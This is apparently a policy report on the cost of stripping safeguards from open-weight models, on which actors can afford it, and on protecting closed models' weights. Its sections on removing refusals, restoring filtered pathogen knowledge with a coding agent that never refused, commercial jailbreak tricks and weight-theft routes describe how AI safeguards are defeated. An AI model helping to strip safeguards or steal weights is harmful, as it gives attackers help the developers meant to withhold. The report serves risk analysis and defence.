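Only the hourly price for Kimi K2.5 is one someone reported paying. The home computer estimate assumes the machine draws 300 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 70-billion-parameter estimate uses the specialist rental prices given earlier, and the Kimi K3 estimate assumes the same price per GPU as for Kimi K2.5.

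Home computers can run small models for almost nothing. At four bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Small models are less capable, however, and the smallest in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests knew much less about dangerous biology than the largest. Running a frontier model requires renting or buying much more equipment.

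Paying a company to run the model is usually cheaper than renting GPUs. Willison notes that soon after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, seven providers offered it on one marketplace, most of them charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A single user receiving 50 tokens a second would get 180,000 output tokens in an hour, which would cost $2.70. Renting 16 GPUs for that hour would cost about 20 times as much. Providers can charge so little because their machines serve many customers at once, while a private user would leave most of the GPUs' capacity idle. At these prices, the 16 GPUs would have to produce nearly four million output tokens an hour to be worth renting.

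An ordinary provider runs the model with its refusals in place and can see what customers ask. A private copy costs more, but the extra money buys privacy and full control over the weights. Hosted copies without refusals cost little, but the provider can still see the requests.

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they may work through hundreds of steps and reread their earlier work at each one. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network. At developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the DeepSeek tokens must have been repeated input, because CAISI lists DeepSeek's price as $1.74 per million tokens of new input and 1.45 cents per million tokens stored from earlier requests.

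A low price per token saves less money if the model fails at the task. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a mid-range Anthropic model released seven months before it. UK AISI therefore also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. The price advantage is smaller against a cheap closed model. In CAISI's comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

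### Whether AI agents can supply the skill

Getting the software to work takes skill as well as money. Until recently, a person without that skill had to learn it or hire someone who had it, but AI agents can now do some of the work.

The best evidence is an October 2026 experiment in which agents did the whole post-training of a small model. Post-training is everything that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, a base model with four billion parameters and asked them to raise its average score on six kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and following instructions. Each agent had eight GPUs. The agents could use public data but could not train the model on outputs they had obtained by querying a stronger model,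 and no human gave them research advice.

| Version of the model | Tests the agents could see | Tests the agents did not know about |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| After the agents' training | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's own instruction-following version | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Alibaba's own reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents needed 104 hours to match Alibaba's instruction-following version. Their model was better at tasks with many steps and worse at logic and mathematics. The agents mostly combined known methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merging, and training the model on its own best answers.

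The work cost about $11,800, of which $10,800 was for GPUs. The agents cost $1,074, which would pay a human engineer for less than 11 hours at the hypothetical $100 an hour used earlier. The model's score had reached about 60 after $2,400 of spending, and the last six points cost about $8,000.

Post-training a base model is harder than removing refusals from a finished one, but uses many of the same skills. It can also produce a model that doesn't refuse, if whoever trains it leaves out the refusal training. Feng and colleagues estimated that this takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours for somewhat larger models. The agents used 3,086, including all their failed experiments. But Zhou and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and a four-billion-parameter model is far smaller than a frontier model.

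The agents also had a lot of help that a newcomer would lack. People had built software that ran the training jobs, recovered from crashes, cleaned the data and scored the results, and had improved it after watching earlier agents get stuck. They also supplied starter code, which raised the model's score to 36.4 before the agents did any research. Of the public data, the agents relied most on data from stronger models, so their work depended on distillation that others had already paid for.

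The Kimi K2.5 experimenter had none of that software and had to build almost everything with an AI assistant, Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant was very good at fixing problems that produced an error message, but much worse at noticing when something was merely slow or expensive. It accepted the hours-long method of unpacking the weights, did not account for GPU memory limits until the experimenter pointed them out, and handled items one at a time until the experimenter asked whether that was necessary.

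The experimenter had no doctorate in computer science, but did have a technical background and a sense of what things should cost. Someone with neither might have paid for the waste without noticing it. The experimenter also thought the assistant would have done well with a detailed plan, which suggests that it lacked knowledge of how to handle a model this large.

The two cases are more consistent than they first appear. The assistant failed at managing memory, time and machines, which were largely the tasks that Zhou and colleagues' software handled for their agents. The researchers argue that carrying out experiments now limits agents more than thinking of them does. Their model was also about 250 times smaller than Kimi K2.5, so it fit easily on each agent's machine.

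The assistant was also the older model by some months, and newer agents may no longer make the same mistakes. No published experiment appears to show an agent modifying a trillion-parameter model on its own. The evidence so far suggests that agents can replace much of the expertise needed for small models, but that large ones still require a person who can tell when the agent is wasting money. That requirement may not last long, because the software for a given large model only needs to be written once. The experimenter expected a repeat with the finished code to cost less than a quarter as much as the first attempt.

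Agents have another weakness that better software would not fix. The four agents in the experiment checked the format, length and difficulty of their training data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct. If an agent removes a model's refusals for someone who knows little about the subject, both may fail to notice that the model's instructions are wrong.

A closed assistant may also refuse to help remove another model's safeguards, and its provider may notice the request. An open-weight agent with its refusals already removed avoids both problems, though it will be some months behind the best closed agents.

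### The bill for one large model

The table adds up the costs for Kimi K2.5. It assumes that the model already has the knowledge its user wants, and that removing the safeguards takes ten hours of work at $100 an hour and the full $500 in computing.

| Term | One eight-hour day of use | Thirty days without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | $0 | $0 |
| Removing refusals | $500 | $500 |
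| Running the model | $144 | $12,960 |
| Skilled labour | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $1,644 | $14,460 |
| Share spent on removal | 30% | 3% |

Labour is the largest expense for a day's use of the model, while machines are the largest for a month's use. A ready-made copy saves the $500 and most of the labour, so a day's use could cost less than $200. It cuts the bill for a month's use by about a tenth. Even if removal were free, running a private model of this size around the clock would cost about $13,000 a month.

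## Which actors can now do it, and how much that changes the danger

Running Kimi K2.5 privately costs about $1,600 for a day and about $14,500 for a month, which is too expensive for some people and negligible for others. The table applies the cost calculation to five kinds of actor.

| Actor | What it can run | What still limits it | Main change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Models of about 30 billion parameters at home; larger ones through a host | Skill, and spotting wrong answers | Home models are now months behind the frontier instead of far below it |
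| Small group with $5,000 | A trillion-parameter model for up to 11 days | Skilled labour | There is a near-frontier model to download |
| Criminal business | Any open-weight model | Whether a private copy earns more than it costs | AI coding assistants have become ordinary tools |
| Company hosting models for others | Any open-weight model, for many customers at once | Hardware, customers and the law | A stripped model can be on sale days after release |
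| State | Any open-weight model at scale; a few states can train their own | Chips, and access to the best closed weights | States that can't train a frontier model can download something close |

### Individuals and small groups

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag may be somewhat longer in practice, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Still, small open models have improved greatly since 2023. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, a seven-billion-parameter open model from October 2023 scored 18%, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-4 scored 42% a month later. In July 2025, a 32-billion-parameter open model scored 74%, almost matching OpenAI's o1 score from seven months earlier.

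A person with a good home computer can download, for free, a model that runs on it and already has its safeguards removed. But they have no way to tell whether its answers are right. They can use a bigger model through a hosting company for about $20 a month, but the company can then read their requests.

A small group with $5,000 can consider a private copy of a much larger model. The budget below covers 100 hours with Kimi K2.5. It assumes that a first attempt at removal takes four times the $500 and ten hours the evaluators spent, that labour costs $100 an hour, and that setting up a ready-made copy takes ten hours.

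| Term | Group removes the refusals itself | Group uses a ready-made copy |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | $0 | $0 |
| Removing refusals: the run that works | $500 | $0 |
| Removing refusals: failed attempts | $1,500 | $0 |
| Supplying missing knowledge | $0 | $0 |
| Running the model for 100 hours | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Skilled labour | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $7,800 | $2,800 |
| Total if members do the work unpaid | $3,800 | $1,800 |

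A group can afford to remove a model's safeguards itself if one of its members has the skill, but not if it has to hire an expert. If someone else has already shared a copy with the safeguards removed, both kinds of group can afford to get one.

The zero cost for missing knowledge is the least certain item in the estimate. If the developer had thoroughly filtered out the knowledge the group wanted, scaling up the $200 of computing in *Deep Ignorance* to a model this size gives a cost of about $900 to $29,000, depending on whether the scaling counts only the parameters in use at a time or all of them. Training data would cost extra.

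One recent experiment suggests that this step takes less skill than it used to. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes work on Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used an AI coding agent to restore some of the missing knowledge. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused.

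The recovery was only partial. The researchers measured how well the model predicted each letter of a virus's genetic sequence, on a scale where random guessing among DNA's four letters scores 4 and lower is better. The median score fell from 3.61 to 2.44 for viruses in the training data. For viruses held back as a test, it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which could have been chance. The agent could also use published code that an expert who did the same job earlier didn't have. The researchers think the modified model adds little risk, since other public models already do better. But the agent did most of a job that had recently taken a specialist several weeks.

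### Criminal businesses

A criminal business with steady income could pay the roughly $41,000 a month it costs to run Kimi K3 privately. The best evidence on whether criminals want to is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They analysed 97,895 threads posted on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. They later added data up to July 2026.

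The study found much discussion of models stripped of their safeguards, but very little sign of anyone succeeding with them. In most posts, people asked for free access or speculated about the future. People claiming to have built one well-known criminal chatbot admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Experienced users got more out of ordinary coding assistants, mostly for routine programming, and beginners still did better with ready-made attack scripts. The clearest gains were in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where criminals already relied on automation.

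Cost helps explain this. Many of the schemes on these forums bring in a few hundred dollars a week, which would pay for about a day of running Kimi K2.5 on rented GPUs. Forum users also complained that models they could run offline were slower and much worse than commercial ones.

That complaint may be out of date, because the data end on July 10, 2026, seven weeks before Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3. The forums are also weak evidence about organised crime groups or state hackers, and people with a profitable method have a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers on these forums would want to advertise real gains. That is a fair point about the open market, but it doesn't apply to a closed gang.

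### Hosting companies and states

A company that hosts models can spread every cost over its customers. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 is a one-time cost of $1,200, which 60 monthly subscriptions at $20 each would cover. Hardware is a larger, continuing cost. Renting three GPUs around the clock costs roughly $4,000 to $15,000 a month, or another 200 to 700 subscriptions, though three GPUs might not be able to serve that many people at once.

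A host matters more than its line in the table suggests, because all its customers can do without the hardware and most of the skill. Hosts are also the easiest of the five actors to find and regulate, because a company that sells subscriptions needs a website, a way to take payments and somebody willing to rent it machines.

The falling price of removing safeguards changes little for states, which could always afford it. Most states are limited mainly by chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China about 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with GPUs.

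Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, though, and smugglers get around export controls. Gomes describes one network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia GPUs in under a year before US prosecutors broke it up. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 GPUs, enough to run more than 200 copies of Kimi K3. But a state that wants the very best models has to train or steal them.

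### What should replace removal in a threat model

A threat model is a description of who might cause harm, what they would need and what stands in their way. For misuse of AI, it can be written roughly as:

expected attacks = people who try × chance the model helps × chance the help is good enough × chance they carry it out

Suppose 100 people try, an ordinary model helps 30% of the time, the help is good enough in 20% of those cases, and 5% of the people who get good help manage to use it. That gives 0.3 expected attacks. A model that never refuses helps 100% of the time, which raises the result to 1.0. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a model can't help more than 100% of the time. Once somebody has removed a model's safeguards, any further increase in danger has to come from more people trying, better help, or more people managing to use it.

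It therefore makes sense to assume that every open-weight model will comply with every request. This isn't quite true on the day of release, and nobody has published what it costs to remove safeguards from the very largest models. But GLM-5.3 was on sale without many of its safeguards three days after release, and a defence plan that depends on such a short delay offers little protection.

Three obstacles remain. The first is access to the most capable weights, since Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months this year. The second is hardware, which a hosting provider can supply. The third is carrying out what the model advises.

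How much this last obstacle matters depends on the crime. A hacker can let the model carry out much of the attack, so better weights and more computing lead fairly directly to more harm. A biological weapon also requires laboratory work and correct advice. In Russinovich's tests, about 20% of an undefended stripped model's answers to hazardous questions contained a fatal error. If a project relied on ten such answers, with independent errors that nobody caught, the chance that all ten were sound would be about 11%. Better models will raise that chance, which is another reason to monitor capability more closely than refusals.

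Cheap safeguard removal also affects the first term. People who would have given up after a refusal may persist if a model helps them in private and without judgement. No published study measures how many people this affects.

### What the terrorism pilot measured

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the most direct test so far of what models will do for terrorists. The organisation tested 27 leading models, including two with their safeguards removed, on nearly 2,500 requests based on real terrorist activity.

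| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses that gave usable help beyond an easy web search | About a third |
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Responses that began with a refusal and then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Compliance of the two stripped models | 89% and 100% |
| Compliance when the user called the request "research" | 42%, up from 17% |

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about some other weapons. Closed models were not consistently safer than open ones.

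The two stripped models raise the overall figure a little. If all 27 models answered the same number of requests, and every compliant answer from the stripped ones counted as usable help, the other 25 gave usable help about 28% of the time. Stripping a model would then make it give a terrorist usable help roughly three times as often. Anyone can already get usable help 42% of the time by claiming to be a researcher, and a stripped model would give it a little over twice as often as that.

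Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a floor. It asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. A persistent user would probably get more harmful answers from the ordinary models, which would narrow the gap between them and the models with their safeguards removed.

The pilot's bigger weakness as evidence of uplift (what a model adds to what a person could do without it) is that it graded text, not how well people did a task. A response can contain more than a web search would find and still not help a novice who can't follow it. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give one group of people a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each got with a task.

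The organisation also counts real incidents, and by July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. They show that violent people use AI, but not that the deaths would have been avoided without it. The published count also doesn't separate models stripped of their safeguards from ordinary ones.

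### Arguments that the added danger is small

The oldest objection, that the information is already online, is largely right about single facts. It is less convincing about help that continues over weeks, in which a model explains, corrects mistakes and answers the next question. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of ability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. If so, sustained tutoring is the help that matters, because it builds ability. The objection hardly applies to hacking, where an agent does the work itself.

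Sceptics also argue that violent groups are slow to take up new technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects terrorists to rely on existing commercial and open tools, with an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge found evidence against slow uptake in interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions were using AI for planning, weapons support, security and reviews of past missions. ADF Magazine adds that they had specialised units and internal training for using AI.

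The study relies on the memories of former members of terrorist groups, and most of the interviews date from 2023 and 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). It is still good evidence that such groups do not ignore AI. The tools the interviewees described were ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, which also supports CSIS's view that terrorists will use whatever tools are available.

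The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that nobody needs a stripped model when ordinary ones comply so often. Besides the terrorism pilot, the evidence includes a joint investigation, reported by SOFX, in which eight of ten chatbots helped teenage users plan violence. Even Claude, the only one that reliably discouraged them, refused in just 68% of responses.

A provider can fix an ordinary model or ban its user, but it can do neither with a stripped model. On the cybercrime forums, tricks for getting past commercial safeguards became hard to find after late 2024 and usually worked for only days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add real friction even when people can get around them. A stripped model permanently removes that friction and leaves the provider with no record of use. Its advantage should therefore grow as commercial safeguards improve, and forum discussions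 had already begun to shift towards offline models for this reason. For now, the added danger from stripping seems modest for one-off questions and larger for long projects that need privacy and reliability.

Another argument against restricting open models is that researchers need them. Even Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the TamperBench researchers, calls them "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The cybercrime study, for example, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to sort the forum threads on the researchers' own machines, so that sensitive data never went to an outside company. About 80% of the threads the model picked out were relevant, but it put nearly all of them in the wrong category. Tech Against Terrorism says it doesn't want a ban on open models either. It wants developers to test for terrorist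 misuse before release, and governments to track how stripped models spread.

Gomes also argues that restricting open models would not solve the problem, because customers can remove a closed model's refusals through its fine-tuning service. Customers could do this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but the argument is weaker now that providers have tightened their checks and OpenAI is closing its service. Gomes argues more convincingly that restrictions in one country could push users towards foreign hosts and private copies that nobody monitors.

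### Controls outside the model

If safeguards inside an open model can't be relied on, controls have to go elsewhere. Gomes proposes building them into chips, which would log large training runs and limit unapproved ones. This could help detect the training of a new frontier model, but it is badly suited to preventing the removal of safeguards, which takes far less computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. One pass in the earlier fine-tuning example takes roughly 16 million times fewer. A limit low enough to catch that would also catch a great deal of ordinary university research.

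On the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Righetti and colleagues argue for checks at the point where a digital plan becomes a physical object. Their main proposal is mandatory screening of DNA synthesis, which would require companies that make DNA to order to check orders for dangerous sequences before filling them. They also want oversight of cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers.

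These checks are appealing because they work regardless of which model gave the advice, who removed its safeguards, or whether AI was involved at all. A DNA company's legal duties stay the same even though a coding agent can retrain a model over a weekend. The checks also apply to the small number of firms that make DNA or run laboratories, rather than to everyone with a computer.

Current screening systems miss some AI-designed sequences that have the same harmful function as a known sequence but look different. Righetti and colleagues suggest using AI to improve the screening. They present physical checks as one of several layers, along with identity checks for users of powerful biological models and tests of whether coding agents will help modify such models.

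They would also restrict new datasets on dangerous pathogens. They suggest that data may matter more than computing, and give the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. They estimate that it cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 now, while the public data it learned from cost about $12 billion to produce. But secrecy can only protect unpublished data, and Lukosiute's agent assembled its training set from public sources.

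None of this helps against hacking, which involves no physical step like ordering DNA. The closest substitute for a physical check is fixing flaws before anyone can exploit them. That is getting harder now that models such as GLM-5.3 can turn a security fix into an attack before users receive the fix. If software companies delivered fixes faster, that would do more good than any refusals the developer of an open model can build in.

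## What cheap removal means for protecting weights

Checks on DNA orders and faster software fixes have to protect against every open-weight model already in circulation. Developers of the most capable closed models can still act earlier, by preventing theft of the weights.

### The argument, step by step

1. Someone who steals a closed model's weights leaves the developer's filters and customer checks behind, and can train away the refusals.
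2. On open-weight models, removing refusals has cost at most about $1,200. A stolen closed model is therefore, in effect, an unaligned one.
3. The harm a thief could do depends on what the model can do once it complies with every request.
4. Developers should therefore match their protection of the weights to the model's ability without safeguards, however safely the public version behaves.

RAND (2024) used similar reasoning when it proposed its scale for weight security. In its view, a thief who has a model's weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, to misuse it without restriction. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centres, Thiergart (2025) adds that a thief can strip out the safety training.

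If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon but its filters block nearly every such request, the developer could reasonably decide that the public service is safe. But someone who steals the weights doesn't get the filters, so the developer should decide how to guard the weights based on what the model can do without them. Developers can measure this by testing with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards.

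Data filtering is the exception to the first step, because its effects remain after the weights are stolen. A developer that had thoroughly filtered dangerous biology out of its training data could consider that when deciding how much protection the weights need, as long as it also allowed for the knowledge that further training might restore.

### Whether it holds for closed frontier models

Nobody appears to have published the cost of removing refusals from the stolen or borrowed weights of a leading closed model. The closest evidence is the 2023 experiment that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples for less than $0.20, but that training ran on OpenAI's own software, which a thief would not have. The stolen model might also be larger than any open one, and it might run only on software that its developer has never released.

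The rough estimate below allows for both problems. It assumes that the closed model is ten times the size of Kimi K2.5, that removal costs rise in proportion to size, and that a first attempt takes five times as much compute as a successful run.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The run that works | Ten times the $500 for Kimi K2.5 | $5,000 |
| Failed attempts | Four times as much again | $20,000 |
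| Writing the missing software | Five engineers, 500 hours each, at $100 an hour | $250,000 |
| Total | | $275,000 |

That is hundreds of times the published price for an open model, but only about 0.1% of the cost of developing a $300 million model. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, removal would still cost only about 1% as much as developing the model.

A state that can break into a well-guarded company can easily afford $275,000 to remove the safeguards. A disgruntled employee probably can't, and would also need machines to run the model. At the rental price for Kimi K2.5, a model ten times its size would cost well over $100,000 a month to run. But the employee could sell the weights or post them online, and somebody else would then pay for the removal once on everyone's behalf.

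### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It then set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login; limits on who can reach sensitive files |
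| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encryption keys in a managed system; monitoring of all copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
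| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks; eight independent layers |

The top two levels differ mostly in the attacker's effort. RAND describes SL4 attackers as able to mount such operations more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is for the handful of targets that a leading state cares about most.

Independent layers of security help because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing, an attacker would get through two layers 1% of the time and four layers 0.01% of the time. Real layers share weaknesses, such as an administrator who can switch off several at once, so attackers would succeed more often than these figures suggest.

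RAND mainly advises developers to reduce the number of places where an attack could succeed by keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people who can reach them, and giving the rest a narrow interface. Experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights even while a chip is using them, although RAND judged in 2024 that the technology was not yet ready.

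A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights because they are so large. If a system's hardware let out only one megabit per second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take 144 days. The same connection could carry about 31,000 tokens of ordinary answers a second, assuming four bytes per token, which is plenty for a research team. A public service that sent out a million tokens a second would need a limit 32 times as high, and a thief who could hide the weights in that traffic could copy them in less than five days.

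This may be partly why RAND's experts argued so fiercely about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts also disagreed about the top levels as a whole. A few believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed nothing could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. The levels are therefore more useful as rough shared terms for discussing security than as guarantees of it.

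### Which versions to guard

Developers use versions of their models with fewer safeguards for research and testing. A thief who takes an internal version without refusal training, instead of the public version, saves only the cost of removing the safeguards, which is $275,000 on the estimate above and could be a few thousand dollars. A company therefore gains very little by locking up the internal version if it copies the public version to dozens of data centres.

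The difference is much greater when an outsider gets access to a model but not its weights, because that person has to use the model as it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they had access to models that included Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of finding out, which would have been impossible if the contractors had taken the weights. Versions without safeguards need stricter control over who can use them, even if their files need little extra protection.

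Differences in ability matter more in deciding how well to protect weights. An unfiltered version of a model deserves more protection than a filtered one if the filter removed dangerous knowledge, since restoring that knowledge could take data as well as computing. A model that is better than anything on sale also deserves more protection. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff make heavy use of a model the company has no plans to release, and that it is noticeably better than earlier ones at many internal tasks. A security plan that starts on release day would leave such a model exposed, so *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for securing internal models first.

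### Every copy counts

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so protection depends mostly on the worst-guarded copy. Suppose a company keeps ten copies. Nine each have a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, and the tenth, at a careless partner, has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is 5.9%. Making the nine good copies perfectly safe would lower it only to 5%, while bringing the tenth up to their standard would lower it to 1%.

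Copies at cloud companies and other partners therefore need the same protection as those at the developer. RAND lists less secure extra copies as a route to theft, and its measures cover machines run by other organisations. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model, but RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

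### Protection measured in months

Stealing a model is pointless once an equally good one is free to download. The value of protecting the weights can therefore be stated in time:

thief's head start = date when an open model matches the stolen one − date of the theft

The table shows the head start for two lags within the range of published estimates.

| Time of theft | If open models trail by 4 months | If they trail by 8 months |
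|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 6 months | 10 months |
| Release day | 4 months | 8 months |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 5 months |
| Six months after release | None | 2 months |

A developer with a limited security budget should spend it on its newest models, including those still in training, and can relax its protection of a model once open models have overtaken it. General benchmarks are a poor way to judge when that has happened, because open models lag further on some of the hardest tasks, such as writing attacks that exploit browser flaws. A thief who wants such a skill gains more from stealing a closed model than the average lag suggests.

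The months matter most when a dangerous ability first appears and defenders need time to prepare. A theft could end that period without defenders knowing, and they would keep planning as if they still had time.

For a state, the relevant lag is how far its own best models, including any it keeps secret, trail the frontier. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the former White House adviser David Sacks put the US lead over China at six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, warned in the same article that China may have very good models it has not shown. If he is right, stolen weights would be less useful to China than public comparisons suggest.

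Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the head start, and RAND notes that securing any particular copy then has no value. A developer that is unsure what a model can do therefore has a reason to wait before publishing. Waiting achieves nothing unless the developer guards the weights as closely as those of a closed model in the meantime.

### Methods and training data

RAND focused on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model. Someone who had only the training methods would still have to pay for the data and computing, though they would pay less as training gets cheaper.

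Stolen methods can also be used to train more than one model. Suppose a developer's methods are a year ahead of everyone else's, and better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model to a third each year. A rival using public methods would spend $300 million to train a model that the developer could train for $100 million. Stealing the methods would save the rival $200 million on that model, and perhaps more on later ones. Stealing the weights would save $300 million, but only on that model.

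Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are small. Thiergart says an important secret can be a couple of lines of code, and RAND says an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. At the one-megabit-per-second limit, Kimi K3's weights would take 144 days to copy out, but a 100-kilobyte document would take less than a second. More people also need to know the methods than need to copy the weights, so restricting access to methods slows research more.

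Most training text comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the need to keep it secret is less obvious. The text that a developer filters out may be an exception. O'Brien and colleagues expected getting good data to be the main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge. A developer that filters well may be left with a sorted collection of the data an attacker would need. It would make sense to guard that collection like the weights, or to delete it.

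### The SL5 standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), is dated March 2026 and appeared online in May. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though that doesn't commit them or their companies to its contents.

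The draft assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of published research. It is mainly meant for a developer close to automating AI research. Such a developer would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so cutting the model off from the internet would cost less than it does today.

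The design centres on what the draft calls weight enclaves. Each is a group of machines in a single building, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Only code the developer has tested and signed can run in an enclave. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop anyone from copying the weights even if every other defence fails, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted storage devices. Most other research takes place in the wider network, where staff can work without direct access to the weights.

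The draft starts with measures that take years, because a company can't add them in a hurry:

- Buildings need shielding against stray signals and controlled entrances. In April 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quoted a warning that dozens of sites could prove impossible to upgrade to the required level.
- Chips need security features that makers have to design in from the beginning. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection of memory still depends on the server's main processor, and commercial chip makers don't count physical attacks among the threats they defend against.
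- Staff need vetting, with two people present for the most sensitive work. The task force doubts that private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

Starting early also lets developers build the protection before they need to use it. The task force wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Until it switches, a company could own a shielded building and suitable chips without imposing the full restrictions on its researchers.

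Besides weights, the standard covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, incoming data that an attacker could use to sabotage a model, and outputs that a rival could use for distillation. Its first draft leaves out many ordinary controls that SL5 would require, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against a state. If nobody can, developers may be unable to train one model across several sites, or may have to carry data between buildings once a day.

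### Where the laboratories stand

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the newspaper's report.

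Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair because an outsider can miss both good defences and serious gaps. Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not confirm the report independently.

In a risk report in August, Anthropic conceded that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown flaws. The company added that no frontier developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

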